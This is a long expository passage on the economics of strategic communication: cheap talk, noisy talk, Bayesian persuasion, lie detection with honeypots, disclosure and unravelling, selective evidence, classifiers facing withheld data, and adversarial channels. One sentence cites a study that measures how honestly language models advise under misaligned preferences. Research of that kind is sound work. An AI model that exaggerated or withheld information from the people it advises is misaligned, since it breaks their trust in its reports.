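A department that needs 0.133 wants 0.183, which is halfway between 0.067 and 0.3. A department that needs slightly less prefers to say "low", and one that needs slightly more prefers to say "middle".

An equilibrium with N messages exists only if the shortest interval has a positive length, which requires

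b < 1 / (2N(N − 1))

The bias must be below 1/4 for two messages, 1/12 for three and 1/24 for four. A bias of 1/20 is below 1/12 but above 1/24, so the players can use at most three messages. If the bias is 1/4 or more, they cannot use even two, and the office learns nothing.

With three messages, the office's average squared error is 0.0159, compared with 0.0833 if it hears nothing. The message carries 1.40 bits, although the line could carry a figure with any number of decimal places. Repeating "high" wouldn't tell the office where the need lies between 0.467 and 1.

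The vagueness hurts the department as much as the office. The department's average loss is 0.0184, which is the office's average loss plus b². If the department always told the truth and the office believed it, the department would lose only 0.0025. But once the department knows θ, it has a reason to exaggerate, and the office knows this.

Equilibria with one or two messages also exist at this bias. In the equilibrium with one message, the office ignores the department, so it doesn't matter what the department says. Crawford and Sobel show, under some further assumptions, that before the sender learns the state, both players prefer the equilibrium with the most messages. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) compares language models that give advice under misaligned preferences against this maximum. If a model's messages distinguish substantially more intervals than the maximum, the model is revealing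 more than any equilibrium of this kind allows. If they distinguish fewer, the result is harder to interpret, because the model could be playing a less informative equilibrium.

Repeated dealings between a sender and receiver can help even when repeating a message doesn't. If a new project comes up every month, a department that exaggerates now can lose out later. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) studies agreements that the players would never both prefer to abandon. If the players are patient enough, the receiver's average loss can come close to 0.017 even when the bias is extremely large, compared with 0.083 in a single round of cheap talk.

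### A little noise can make biased messages more informative

Blume, Board and Kawamura add noise to this model in *Noisy talk* (2007). With a small probability, a random message replaces the one the sender chose, and the receiver can't tell when this has happened.

Let the bias be 1/10. Without noise, the best equilibrium has two messages with a boundary at 0.3, and the office's loss is 37/1,200, or 0.0308. The bias is above 1/12, so there can't be a third message. Now suppose the line garbles one message in 126. The department reserves one word for needs between 0.04 and 0.32 and another for needs above 0.32. If it needs less than 0.04, it picks a word at random from an endless list of others. A garbled message is also a random word, and it practically never matches one of the two reserved words, so these remain reliable. Any other word is ambiguous. Five times in six it comes from a department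 that needs very little, and one time in six it is a garbled message from a department that could need anything. The office therefore grants

⅚ × 0.02 + ⅙ × 0.5 = 0.1

This generous grant makes the third message possible. A department that needs 0.04 wants 0.14. Without noise, admitting its low need would bring it only 0.02, so it would exaggerate to get 0.18. With noise, the admission brings 0.1, which is as close to 0.14 as 0.18 is.

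The office's average loss falls to 36/1,200, or 0.0300. If the office could have the three intervals without noise, the loss would be 0.0280. Losing one message in 126 raises this to 0.0285, and being unable to tell garbled messages from small requests raises it further to 0.0300.

Blume and colleagues prove that a small enough amount of noise helps both players for every bias below 1/2, except those equal to 1/(2N²) for a whole number N above 1 (1/8, 1/18, 1/32 and so on). For biases from 1/4 up to 1/2, where talk without noise is useless, any amount of noise makes some communication possible.

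The gains are small, though. In the example, the best noise level is one message in 126, which reduces the loss by less than 3%. At a bias of 1/20, the best level is about one in 740, which reduces the loss from 0.0159 to 0.0158. The players also have to know the noise level and agree on an unusual code.

This doesn't contradict Blackwell's theorem, because the department isn't a fixed source of information. The noise changes how the office responds to a low request, which changes what the department is willing to say.

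### Paying to be believed

A sender whose claims the receiver has no reason to believe may still convince the receiver by doing something costly. In the 1970s Michael Spence used education as an example. Suppose employers pay 2 to workers they consider able and 1 to everyone else, and a year of study costs an able worker 0.5 and a less able worker 1. If employers take a year and a half of study as proof of ability, an able worker pays 0.75 to gain 1, while a less able worker would pay 1.5 for the same gain. Only able workers study, so employers can rely on the signal even if workers learn nothing from studying.

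The signal is reliable only if more of it always costs relatively less for the type that wants to stand out, which economists call the Spence–Mirrlees condition. If study cost both kinds of worker 0.5 a year, for example, both would study, so studying wouldn't distinguish them.

Lying itself can also carry a penalty, which in Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* grows the further a message departs from the truth. If there is no penalty, this is cheap talk, and if the penalty is infinite, the sender can withhold information but can't lie. According to Blume and colleagues, Kartik found that among equilibria in which higher states lead to higher messages, only the most informative cheap-talk equilibria can remain as the penalty shrinks towards zero. This is a reason to expect the department to use three messages rather than one if lying makes it even slightly uncomfortable.

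### A prosecutor who must report the results

The department would do better if it could commit to telling the truth before learning what the project needs. *On the Price of Transparency* (2023) proves, within a single model, that as the bias shrinks, a sender's loss falls to zero faster if it can make this commitment than if it cannot.

A sender who can commit in advance to what it will reveal doesn't always choose to reveal everything. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) describe a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict every defendant. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least one half. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which tests to order and which witnesses to call, but must by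 law report the full result.

The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts 30% of defendants if the investigation always finds the truth. Out of 100 defendants, the prosecutor's best investigation incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is then guilty with probability exactly one half, which is enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60 people, knowing that only 30 of them are guilty.

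The judge reasons correctly. Her belief moves from 0.3 to either 0 or 0.5, and its expected value stays at 0.3, as the splitting lemma requires. Kamenica and Gentzkow find the best investigation by concavification, the method Aumann and Maschler used for repeated games.

The investigation gives the judge 0.28 bits of information but doesn't make her decisions more accurate. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right about 70 defendants in 100. With the investigation, she is right about the 40 she acquits and half of the 60 she convicts, which is also 70. Her accuracy doesn't improve because the prosecutor makes the evidence just strong enough for her to convict.

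All of this depends on the duty to report. Kamenica and Lin (2024), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, consider the same prosecutor without that duty. The prosecutor would describe every defendant in whatever words led to conviction, so the judge would learn nothing from the description and would always acquit. The duty to report therefore raises the conviction rate from 0% to 60%.

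Kamenica and Lin also show that, when there are finitely many states and actions, commitment helps the sender exactly when the sender's best rule involves randomness, except in rare borderline cases. The prosecutor's rule does involve randomness, because it incriminates three in seven innocent defendants at random. If a deterministic rule left the sender wanting to swap one message for another in some state, the sender could do better by making that swap occasionally, without changing the receiver's response, so the rule wouldn't be the best. A sender whose best rule is deterministic therefore has no temptation to break it and needs no commitment.

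The argument fails for the finance office, which can adjust its grant by any amount and so responds to even the rarest exaggeration. The best rule there is to tell the truth without randomizing, but commitment is still valuable. With two actions and many states, commitment makes no difference for about a quarter of possible combinations of preferences, and this share falls to 1/27 with three actions.

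### When lies sometimes show

So far the receiver has had no way to check a message. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) adds a detector that sometimes reveals a lie. It sounds an alarm with probability β when the message is false (the hit rate) and with probability α when it is true (the false-alarm rate). The detector could be software, or it could represent the signs liars give off unintentionally. If β = α, alarms are uninformative and the game is ordinary cheap talk.

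One application is the honeypot, a decoy computer that no legitimate user visits. Any activity on it reveals an intruder, and defenders can study what the intruder does. Honeypots are normally quieter than real systems, so a defender may run programs that simulate traffic and mouse movements on a honeypot to make it look real, or reduce the visible activity on a real system to make it look like a honeypot. An attacker can sometimes notice these tricks, for example when all the traffic comes from one automated source.

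The attacker decides whether to attack each system or leave it alone. Choosing correctly is worth 15 to the attacker if the system is real and 22 if it is a honeypot. The defender always wants the attacker to choose wrongly. The hit rate is 0.9 and the false-alarm rate is 0.3.

Suppose a fraction p of the systems are honeypots and the defender makes every system look active. A real system then sets off a false alarm with probability 0.3, and a disguised honeypot sets off an alarm with probability 0.9. After an alarm, attacking is still worthwhile if

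15 × 0.3 × (1 − p) > 22 × 0.9 × p

which holds if p is below 0.19. Similar calculations for the other cases give five ranges:

| Share of honeypots | How the defender makes systems look | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 9% | All active or all inactive | Attacks every system |
| 9% to 19% | All active | Attacks every system |
| 19% to 67% | A random mixture | Pays attention to appearance and alarms |
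| 67% to 83% | All inactive | Leaves every system alone |
| Above 83% | All active or all inactive | Leaves every system alone |

Outside the middle range, the defender pools, and one kind of system is so common that the attacker ignores even a fairly accurate detector. In the middle range, pooling can't be an equilibrium. If every system looked active and the attacker avoided those with alarms, a disguised honeypot would be attacked only when the detector missed the disguise, which happens 10% of the time. An undisguised honeypot sets off a false alarm 30% of the time. If the attacker takes an alarm to mean that the appearance is false, he will mistake the undisguised honeypot for an active system whenever this happens, so the defender would attract more attacks by leaving the honeypot undisguised.

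When 28% of systems are honeypots, the defender simulates activity on 53% of the honeypots and hides the activity of 9% of the real systems. Out of 100 systems, about 66 real ones and 15 honeypots then look active. Alarms go off for about 20 of these real systems and 13 of the honeypots. An active system with an alarm is therefore real with probability 59%, and at that probability attacking and leaving are equally good for the attacker.

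The attacker believes the appearance if there is no alarm and disbelieves it five times in six if there is one. The attacker therefore disbelieves a true appearance with probability 0.3 × ⅚ = 0.25 and believes a false one with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × ⅙, also 0.25. This makes the attacker wrong about a quarter of the real systems and a quarter of the honeypots, whatever the defender does.

Pawlick and colleagues prove that the attacker's average payoff doesn't depend on the defender's strategy. Like the uninformed player who uses Blackwell's method, this attacker doesn't need to know the opponent's strategy. But the attacker needs the detector's rates to stay the same, and a defender who wrote more convincing simulations would change them.

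### Who gains from a better detector

A detector is aggressive if its hit rate and false-alarm rate add up to more than 1, and conservative if they add up to less. Pawlick and colleagues show that aggressive detectors encourage honest messages and conservative ones encourage false messages. When both kinds of mistake harm the attacker equally, 75% of appearances in the middle range are true with the aggressive detector above, compared with 25% for a conservative detector with a hit rate of 0.7 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1.

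Honest messages don't necessarily leave the receiver better informed. The attacker is wrong a quarter of the time with either detector. The conservative one rarely sounds a false alarm, so when it does sound, the attacker can safely assume the opposite of what the system shows. In the middle range, the attacker's rate of mistakes is

- α/(α + β) with an aggressive detector
- (1 − β)/(2 − α − β) with a conservative one

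For a detector with a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2, both formulas give 20%. The gap between the two rates is 0.6 for all three detectors, so the attacker does best when misses and false alarms are equally likely. Pawlick and colleagues rely on numerical examples to support this claim and the claim that a wider gap helps the receiver, but both follow from these formulas in the middle range.

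The defender may also gain when the attacker gets a better detector. Suppose 10 out of 100 systems are honeypots, and with the original detector the attacker ignores alarms and attacks everything. With a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, the alarms become worth heeding, so the attacker skips the systems that trigger them. The attacker now attacks 81 real systems instead of 90, and 1 honeypot instead of 10. The defender saves nine real systems and loses nine chances to trap the attacker, and so gains overall if an attack on a real system does more harm than a trap does good.

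The attacker gains too, avoiding nine honeypots but missing nine real systems. Both can gain because their interests aren't exactly opposed, although on any one system each wants the other to fail. Pawlick and colleagues conclude that defenders shouldn't always try to remove every sign of a honeypot, since a visible sign can deter an attack. When 40% of the systems in their numerical example were honeypots, however, the defender did best against the least accurate detector. In the middle range the attacker already uses the alarms, so it makes fewer mistakes about both kinds of system if the detector improves while the sum of its two rates stays the same.

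### How much truth a receiver can extract

A receiver can also discourage lies by committing to a response in advance. If the finance office promises to grant any request up to 0.95, and the department's bias is 1/20, the department asks for 0.05 more than it needs, or for 0.95 if that is less. The office's average squared error is then 0.0023, about a seventh of its error under cheap talk. The office accepts a small, predictable exaggeration, but it learns almost exactly what most projects need.

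Vora and Kulkarni (2020), in *Information Extraction from a Strategic Sender*, ask how much a receiver with this power can learn without any errors. The receiver announces how it will interpret each message, and the sender then chooses messages to suit its own preferences. In their example, the state is one of three symbols, and the sender's payoff depends on the true symbol and on what the receiver takes it to be:

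| True symbol | Receiver concludes 0 | Receiver concludes 1 | Receiver concludes 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

If the receiver takes every message at face value, the sender reports 0 as 1. The sender is indifferent between reporting 1 truthfully and reporting it as 2, so the receiver can only count on it to report 2 truthfully.

Now suppose the receiver announces that it will read the message "1" as a 2. A sender who sees 0 can no longer make the receiver conclude 1. It would rather the receiver conclude 0 than 2, so it tells the truth. The receiver now recovers both 0 and 2 but always gets 1 wrong.

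The receiver can find the best set of symbols to accept by linking two symbols if the sender, seeing one of them, would be at least as happy for the receiver to conclude the other. Here 0 is linked to 1, and 1 is linked to 2. Vora and Kulkarni prove that the most the receiver can recover is the largest set of symbols with no links between them, which here is 0 and 2.

The same method works for long sequences of symbols, where the sender's payoff is the average over the sequence. The information extraction capacity is the factor by which the number of sequences the receiver can recover grows with each added symbol. Vora and Kulkarni's bounds give a capacity of exactly 2 in this example, or 1 bit per symbol, while a truthful sender could convey log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits per symbol. For sequences of ten symbols, the receiver recovers 1,024 of the 59,049 possible sequences.

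The capacity is hard to compute in general because a difficult problem that Claude Shannon posed in 1956 is a special case of it. Shannon asked how many messages a noisy line can carry with no chance of confusion. He linked two symbols if noise could make them look the same, whereas Vora and Kulkarni link them if the sender would be willing to pass one off as the other.

A receiver can learn more by considering many symbols together than one at a time. Vora and Kulkarni mention the boy who cried wolf. Suppose he gains 1 when the villagers believe in a wolf that isn't there, and loses 2 when they don't believe in a real one. On any single day, he would cry wolf whatever he saw, so the villagers learn nothing. But suppose he reports on ten days at once, and they accept only reports of wolves on exactly five days. If wolves came on five days, he can invent one only by denying another, for a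 net loss of 1, so he tells the truth. The villagers accept 252 of the 1,024 possible reports. As the number of days grows, the capacity approaches one bit per day.

This count ignores how likely each sequence is. If wolves come at random on half of all days, they come on exactly five days out of ten only about a quarter of the time. Otherwise, the villagers get at least one day wrong. The receiver must also know the sender's payoffs and be able to keep to the rule it announced, even when it would later prefer a different interpretation.

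When the line is also noisy, Vora and Kulkarni show that the receiver can recover information at the sender's extraction capacity or at the rate the line can carry without error, whichever is lower. With the three-symbol sender, a line that carries 1 bit per symbol without error is therefore as good as a perfect line. A perfect line could carry another 0.58 bits per symbol, but the receiver can't use them because accepting any more sequences would give the sender a reason to lie.

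## Silence and withheld evidence

The boy who cried wolf could report a wolf on any day. Many senders have less freedom because the receiver can check whatever they show. A company can't easily forge audited accounts, and neither can an applicant forge an exam certificate, but either can withhold the document. The receiver then has to work out what the missing document means.

### Why silence can reveal everything

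Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller with a box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. Only the seller knows the number. The seller can leave the label blank or write any true statement on it, such as "at least three apples", but can't write a false one, because buyers can count the apples afterwards and hold the seller to the label.

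Suppose all the numbers are equally likely, and buyers pay for an unlabelled box as if it held the average, 50. A seller with more than 50 apples then does better by labelling the box. Once those sellers do so, the unlabelled boxes hold 25 apples on average, so buyers lower their price, and sellers with more than 25 label theirs too. The average for unlabelled boxes falls to 12.5, then to 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.5, until only the seller of an empty box has no reason to label it. Economists call this unravelling. Vague labels unravel too. Buyers take "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven apples would have written "at least seven".

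Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gives a shorter proof for a salesman who holds any number of facts about a product. The salesman can always show everything, so whatever he reports must leave the buyer with an estimate of quality at least as high as the full data would. In equilibrium the buyer's estimates are also right on average, so they can't be too high either. The buyer therefore always ends up with the estimate that the full data would give.

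This salesman wants to sell as much as possible whatever the quality, so his interests are much further from the buyer's than the department's were from the finance office's. The finance office couldn't check the department's messages, which separated at most three levels of need. But the buyer here learns everything relevant, because a salesman with a good product can prove that it is good.

The buyer also has to respond sensibly to any report, including an unexpected one. Milgrom notes another Nash equilibrium, in which the buyer ignores every report and the salesman therefore says nothing useful. Requiring the buyer to act on relevant information rules out this equilibrium.

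Grossman concluded from this that if buyers can check claims easily, a law against lying is enough, and a law that forces sellers to disclose adds nothing. Warranties can also reveal quality when it is too hard to describe. A carmaker can't easily prove that it builds cars well, but anyone can see whether a car breaks down. If the chance of a breakdown depends only on quality and buyers dislike risk, they will conclude that a seller who offers less than a full warranty is trying to mislead them.

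### When some senders have nothing to show

Unravelling requires the buyer to know that the seller has evidence. Milgrom pointed out that his proof in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested making the amount of evidence random and impossible to verify, but did not pursue the idea. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, used this kind of uncertainty to explain why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts.

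Suppose a sender's quality x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With probability q, the sender has no evidence and must stay silent. Otherwise, the sender can either prove x or stay silent. The receiver values each sender at the sender's expected quality, and every sender wants to be valued as highly as possible.

Suppose that senders with evidence stay silent when x is below some threshold t. Silent senders then make up a fraction q + (1 − q)t of the total. Those without evidence have an average quality of ½, and those who are hiding evidence have an average of t/2. The receiver should therefore value a silent sender at

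V(t) = [q × ½ + (1 − q)t × t/2] / [q + (1 − q)t]

A sender exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between proving t and staying silent, so V(t) = t. Multiplying out gives

(1 − q)t² + 2qt − q = 0

and the positive solution is

t = (√q − q)/(1 − q) = √q/(1 + √q)

With this threshold, the fraction of senders who stay silent, q + (1 − q)t, simplifies to √q. A fraction q of all senders lack evidence, so they make up q/√q = √q of the silent senders, and the remaining 1 − √q are withholding evidence.

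| Senders without evidence | Others stay silent below | Total silent | Share of the silent who are hiding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 4% | 0.17 | 20% | 80% |
| 1% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 1% | 99% |

When some senders have no evidence, others can withhold theirs and pass as having none. If one sender in 100 has nothing to show, nine of the others can stay silent too. Withholding falls as senders without evidence become rarer, but slowly. When they become 100 times rarer, silence becomes only ten times rarer.

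This hurts the senders without evidence. Their average quality is ½, but when q is 1% the receiver values them at 0.09, because they can't prove that they have nothing to show. The receiver is also worse off, with an average squared error of 0.0028 in equilibrium, compared with 0.0008 if everyone with evidence showed it.

Both kinds of hiding produce the same silence here. Senders without evidence are silent whatever the receiver does, so their silence is statistical. Senders with evidence hide it strategically, when their quality is below the value the receiver gives to silence. Evidence is equally likely to be missing at every quality, so if only the senders without it were silent, their silence would satisfy coarsening at random, and a receiver could correctly value it at ½. But if a receiver valued silence at ½ when 1% of senders lack evidence and the rest can hide theirs, every informed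 sender below ½ would stay silent. About half of all senders would then be silent, and their average quality would be about 0.25.

The finance office did better by committing to a response in advance, but this receiver can't. If the receiver promises to value silence at t, the average squared error is

q(⅓ − t + t²) + (1 − q)t³/3

Setting its derivative to zero gives the same quadratic equation as before, so the equilibrium value is already the best promise.

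Costs can also keep senders quiet. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) gives the condition for disclosure when a sender must pay c to show evidence, and applies it to senders who may also lack evidence. At the threshold quality t, t − c equals the receiver's estimate of quality after silence. If quality is uniform between 0 and 1, c is 0.05, and everyone has evidence, the condition is t − 0.05 = t/2, so senders with quality below 0.1 stay silent. If 1% of senders lack evidence, the threshold rises to about 0.15.

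In Dye's model, the share of senders who stay silent doesn't depend on how widely quality varies. If quality ran from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, the threshold would be 100 times higher and the same share would stay silent. But *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) finds that when the market reads disclosures imperfectly, firms disclose less often in more uncertain environments.

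### Whether people read silence sceptically

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested unravelling in a laboratory game. The sender sees a secret number from 1 to 5 and either shows it to the receiver or says nothing. The receiver then guesses the number. The sender earns more for higher guesses, and the receiver earns more for closer ones. Everyone knows that the sender has seen the number, so in theory receivers should take silence to mean 1.

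Senders showed high numbers and withheld low ones. Their stated beliefs about how receivers would respond were accurate on average, and senders who expected a generous response to silence withheld more. Many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence, at least without repeated feedback on earlier rounds.

Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, repeated a game of this kind and added a version in which the sender has two numbers and can show both, one or neither. They expected that seeing only one number would make receivers more suspicious.

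| | One number | Two numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Senders show a 1 or a 2 | 16.5% | 33.4% |
| Senders show any number | 57.2% | 65% |
| Receivers' average guess for a hidden number | About 3 | About 3 |

The five numbers average 3, so by guessing 3, receivers were on average treating silence as uninformative. In the game with one number, the disclosure rates imply that nearly four in five hidden numbers were 1s or 2s and the average hidden number was about 2. Senders with low numbers were therefore right to keep quiet. With two numbers, senders disclosed more because they expected receivers to become more sceptical, but the receivers' beliefs hardly changed.

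Farina and Leccese report that the departure from the theory tended to disappear as people learned, both in the version of Jin, Luca and Martin's game with feedback and in two older experiments. Scepticism also depends on what is being withheld. Hagenbach and Saucet, in *Motivated Skepticism*, compared neutral secrets with secrets that bore on the receiver's self-image. Receivers were less sceptical when the sceptical reading would have hurt their self-image, but no more sceptical than with neutral secrets when it would have flattered them.

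Naive receivers can't be the whole explanation, though. In a 2015 experiment by Volker Benndorf, Dorothea Kübler and Hans-Theo Normann, a computer played the receiver, and some senders still failed to disclose. By contrast, Farina and Leccese describe two experiments in which senders might have no evidence, as in Dye's model. The results broadly matched the theory. People may find it easier to behave as a theory predicts when it predicts some silence rather than none.

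Studies outside the laboratory also find more silence than unravelling would leave. Alan Mathios reported it for food nutrition labels in 2000, and Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie for restaurant hygiene grades in 2003. These cases are harder to interpret than the laboratory game, in which every sender has a number and can show it for free. A business may have no evidence or may find it costly to publish, and either would explain some silence even if customers were perfectly rational.

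### Showing the best of many results

A sender who speaks can still mislead by showing only the most favourable evidence. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's facts. In equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported.

Suppose half of all products are good. A test gives a favourable result for a good product with probability 2/3 and for a bad one with probability 1/3. The seller runs two tests and shows the buyer the better result. At least one result is favourable for 8 in 9 good products and 5 in 9 bad ones, so a buyer who sees a favourable result should believe the product is good with probability 8/13, or about 62%.

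| Tests the seller runs | Chance the product is good after a favourable result | Information the buyer gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0.08 bits |
| 2 | 62% | 0.11 bits |
| 3 | 58% | 0.10 bits |
| 10 | 50.4% | 0.01 bits |

A buyer is better off when the seller picks which of two test results to show than when the seller has only one, because an unfavourable result then means that both tests went badly. With ten tests, nearly every seller has a favourable result to show, so seeing one tells the buyer almost nothing. Although every result shown is true, the buyer also needs to know how many others there were.

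Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, tested this in six versions of a game. Senders could show at most one or three signals, and they had either exactly that many, 10 or 50. Both players knew these numbers. When senders had no spare signals, they often hid bad ones, as in the earlier experiments. When they had more than they could show, they mostly showed as many as allowed and chose the best ones.

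Receivers correctly became more sceptical of the same evidence as the sender had more evidence to choose from, but they were still too optimistic in every version. Their mistakes about hidden and selected evidence were similar in size, but selection did more damage overall because it was much more common.

A minority of senders, whom Farina and colleagues call "deception averse", revealed more than the theory predicts. They showed their best signals when the true state was high, but withheld high signals that might have misled the receiver when it was low. Because of these senders, requiring everyone to fill every available place has mixed effects even when there are no spare signals. The rule stops some senders from hiding bad evidence, but it also stops deception-averse senders from informing the receiver by holding signals back. When senders have many more signals than places, the rule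 achieves little because they already fill the places with their best signals.

### Missing features that depend on the classifier

A receiver that judges thousands of people may use a classifier, a program that learns from past cases whether to accept or reject new ones. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when applicants can leave out some of their features, the pieces of data that the classifier uses.

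One example is a college that requires a score from at least one of two admission tests, the SAT and the ACT. Some applicants take only one test, for ordinary reasons such as a scheduling conflict. Others take both and report only the better score, and the college can't tell the two groups apart.

Suppose past records show that a college should accept applicants who took only the ACT and did well, but reject those with a high ACT score and a low SAT score. If the college adopts this rule, applicants in the second group will leave out their SAT scores and get in. If it rejects everyone who reports only an ACT score, applicants in the second group gain nothing by leaving out their SAT scores. The pattern of missing scores therefore depends on the rule, so the college can't learn it from records collected before the rule existed.

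If every applicant had taken both tests, the college could reject all incomplete applications, and everyone would report both scores. This unravelling fails when some applicants really didn't take one of the tests, for the same reason as in Dye's model. In the example, the best rule accepts only applicants who report a high SAT score. It rejects those who took only the ACT and did well, because others could imitate them by withholding their SAT scores.

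Krishnaswamy and colleagues look for truthful classifiers, which never give an applicant a better result for leaving something out. This restriction does not reduce accuracy, because any classifier has a truthful equivalent that accepts everyone who could have been accepted by leaving something out, and so makes the same decision about each person. Dye's receiver could do the same by valuing anyone who proves a lower quality as highly as someone who stays silent. Nobody would then need to hide evidence, but the receiver's valuations would be no more accurate.

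### Three ways to remove the incentive

MINCUT finds the most accurate truthful classifier when the distribution of applicants is known. It labels every possible application "accept" or "reject" to make the fewest mistakes, but it can't reject an application that it would accept if the applicant left something out.

Suppose 12 applicants have a low SAT score and a high ACT score, and 3 of them deserve a place. Another 10 have only a high ACT score, and 7 of them deserve one. Rejecting the first group and accepting the second would make 6 mistakes, but the first group would then withhold their SAT scores and be accepted too. Accepting both groups makes 9 + 3 = 12 mistakes, and rejecting both makes 3 + 7 = 10, so MINCUT rejects both. With many kinds of application, the choices affect one another. MINCUT represents them as a network and uses a standard algorithm to find the set of links to cut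 with the smallest total weight, where each link's weight is the number of mistakes that cutting it would cause. Because MINCUT learns a separate label for each kind of application, it can fit chance patterns in the records and can't label a kind that doesn't appear in them.

Hill-climbing (HC) combines several simpler classifiers. Each uses a fixed set of features and rejects any applicant who lacks one of them. One might use only the SAT score, and another both scores. An applicant gets in if at least one classifier accepts them, and leaving out a feature can only reduce the number of classifiers that might accept them. Krishnaswamy and colleagues prove that every truthful classifier has this form. HC trains the classifiers in turn, each on the applicants that all the others reject, since the rest will get in regardless. It repeats this until the number of mistakes stops falling.

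Incentive-compatible logistic regression (IC-LR) adapts a standard method that multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and accepts applicants whose total is high enough. IC-LR scales every feature so that it is never negative, counts a missing feature as zero, and resets a weight to zero whenever a training step makes it negative. Leaving out a feature can then never raise the total. For a feature that counts against an applicant, such as debt, the designer can add a reversed copy that is larger when the debt is smaller. An applicant who hides the debt gets zero for both the original and the copy.

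### What happens when gaps look random

A common way to handle missing data is to fill each gap with the feature's average or most common value. Applicants whose values are worse than that then have a reason to hide them, just as sellers with few apples had a reason to leave off the label when buyers paid the average price for unlabelled boxes.

Krishnaswamy and colleagues compared the methods on credit records from Australia, Germany, Poland and Taiwan. They balanced the records so that guessing would be right half the time, and deleted 20% of the values at random so that some were missing by chance. They then tested each method on applicants who reported everything they had and, where they could compute the result, on applicants who withheld values whenever doing so would help them. The table gives the average accuracy over 100 runs, with numerical values sorted into ranges. HC used four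 selected features, and the other methods used all of them.

| Method | Australia | Germany | Poland | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling gaps, honest applicants | 80.9% | 65.9% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Filling gaps, strategic applicants | 72.3% | 55.4% | 50.3% | 50.1% |
| IC-LR | 80.5% | 65.3% | 77.3% | 66.7% |
| HC | 79.4% | 63.2% | 69.4% | 64.9% |
| MINCUT | 53.4% | 50.3% | 49.9% | 55.0% |

On the Poland and Taiwan records, the usual method did no better than guessing when applicants were strategic. IC-LR was at most 3 percentage points less accurate than the usual method was with honest applicants, and strategic behaviour couldn't reduce its accuracy further. MINCUT failed because there were too many combinations of features for it to learn. With only four features, again sorted into ranges, the three truthful methods were within about 2 points of one another on each set of records.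 When applicants were strategic, all three beat filling gaps by 3 to 11 points.

Filling gaps matched HC for Australia and Poland when the data had four features that weren't sorted into ranges, because the filled-in values happened to count against the applicant. Another standard method trains a separate classifier for each combination of available features. This gives applicants a choice of classifiers but doesn't account for how they will use it. With four features sorted into ranges, the method's accuracy for Australia fell from 79.6% to 54.2%. HC also gives applicants a choice, but accounts for it during training.

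The simulated applicants in these tests knew the classifier and always found the best features to leave out, so the usual methods might do better against real people who have to guess. The truthful methods don't depend on how well applicants choose what to withhold, but they do need training records from people who withheld nothing. A lender that has used a published rule for years may have only records that its customers have edited. Krishnaswamy and colleagues leave that problem open. They also warn that the methods may hurt people with more genuine gaps in their records, such as immigrants without a credit history.

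## What measures of information capture and what they miss

A lender loses accuracy when applicants withhold data, and a buyer overpays when a seller hides a defect. Information theory measures the missing information in bits, and the amount is the same whether a rival hid the data or a transmitter failed. The theory can still account for an opponent. In the late 1940s, Claude Shannon modelled errors on a line as random events with known probabilities, while Richard Hamming designed codes that withstand any pattern of errors up to a fixed number, including the worst pattern an opponent could choose.

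### Errors placed by an opponent

A sender turns a message into a codeword, a string of 0s and 1s, and sends it over a line that damages some of the symbols. The line may flip a symbol, which the receiver can't see, or erase it, which leaves a visible gap. The capacity of the line is the largest number of message bits per symbol that some code can deliver with practically no mistakes. A line that flips each symbol at random with probability p has capacity 1 − H(p), where H(p) is the entropy of an event with probability p. A line that instead erases each symbol at random with probability p has capacity 1 − p.

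An adversary might instead choose which symbols to damage, up to the same fraction p, knowing the code and seeing each symbol as the sender transmits it, but not the later ones. Bassily and Smith (2014), in *Causal Erasure Channels*, proved that no code can deliver more than 1 − 2p bits per symbol if this adversary erases symbols. Chen, Jaggi and Langberg (2014), in *A characterization of the capacity of online (causal) binary channels*, showed that some codes reach this limit and found the exact capacity when the adversary flips symbols instead of erasing them.

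| Share of symbols damaged | Random flips | Adversary's flips | Random erasures | Adversary's erasures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.531 | 0.527 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

An adversary who saw the whole codeword in advance could do at least as much harm, so the channel's capacity would also be zero at 25% flips or 50% erasures.

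Suppose the codeword has 1,000 symbols, the adversary may erase 200, and the sender tries to deliver more than 600 bits. The adversary does nothing for the first 600 symbols, which can't identify a message of more than 600 bits. It then picks another codeword that begins with the same 600 symbols and erases every later symbol on which the two codewords differ. Two codewords picked at random from a large set differ on at most about half of their symbols, so 200 erasures are often enough for the remaining 400. The received string then fits two messages equally well, and the receiver can only guess. Bassily and Smith call this attack "wait and push".

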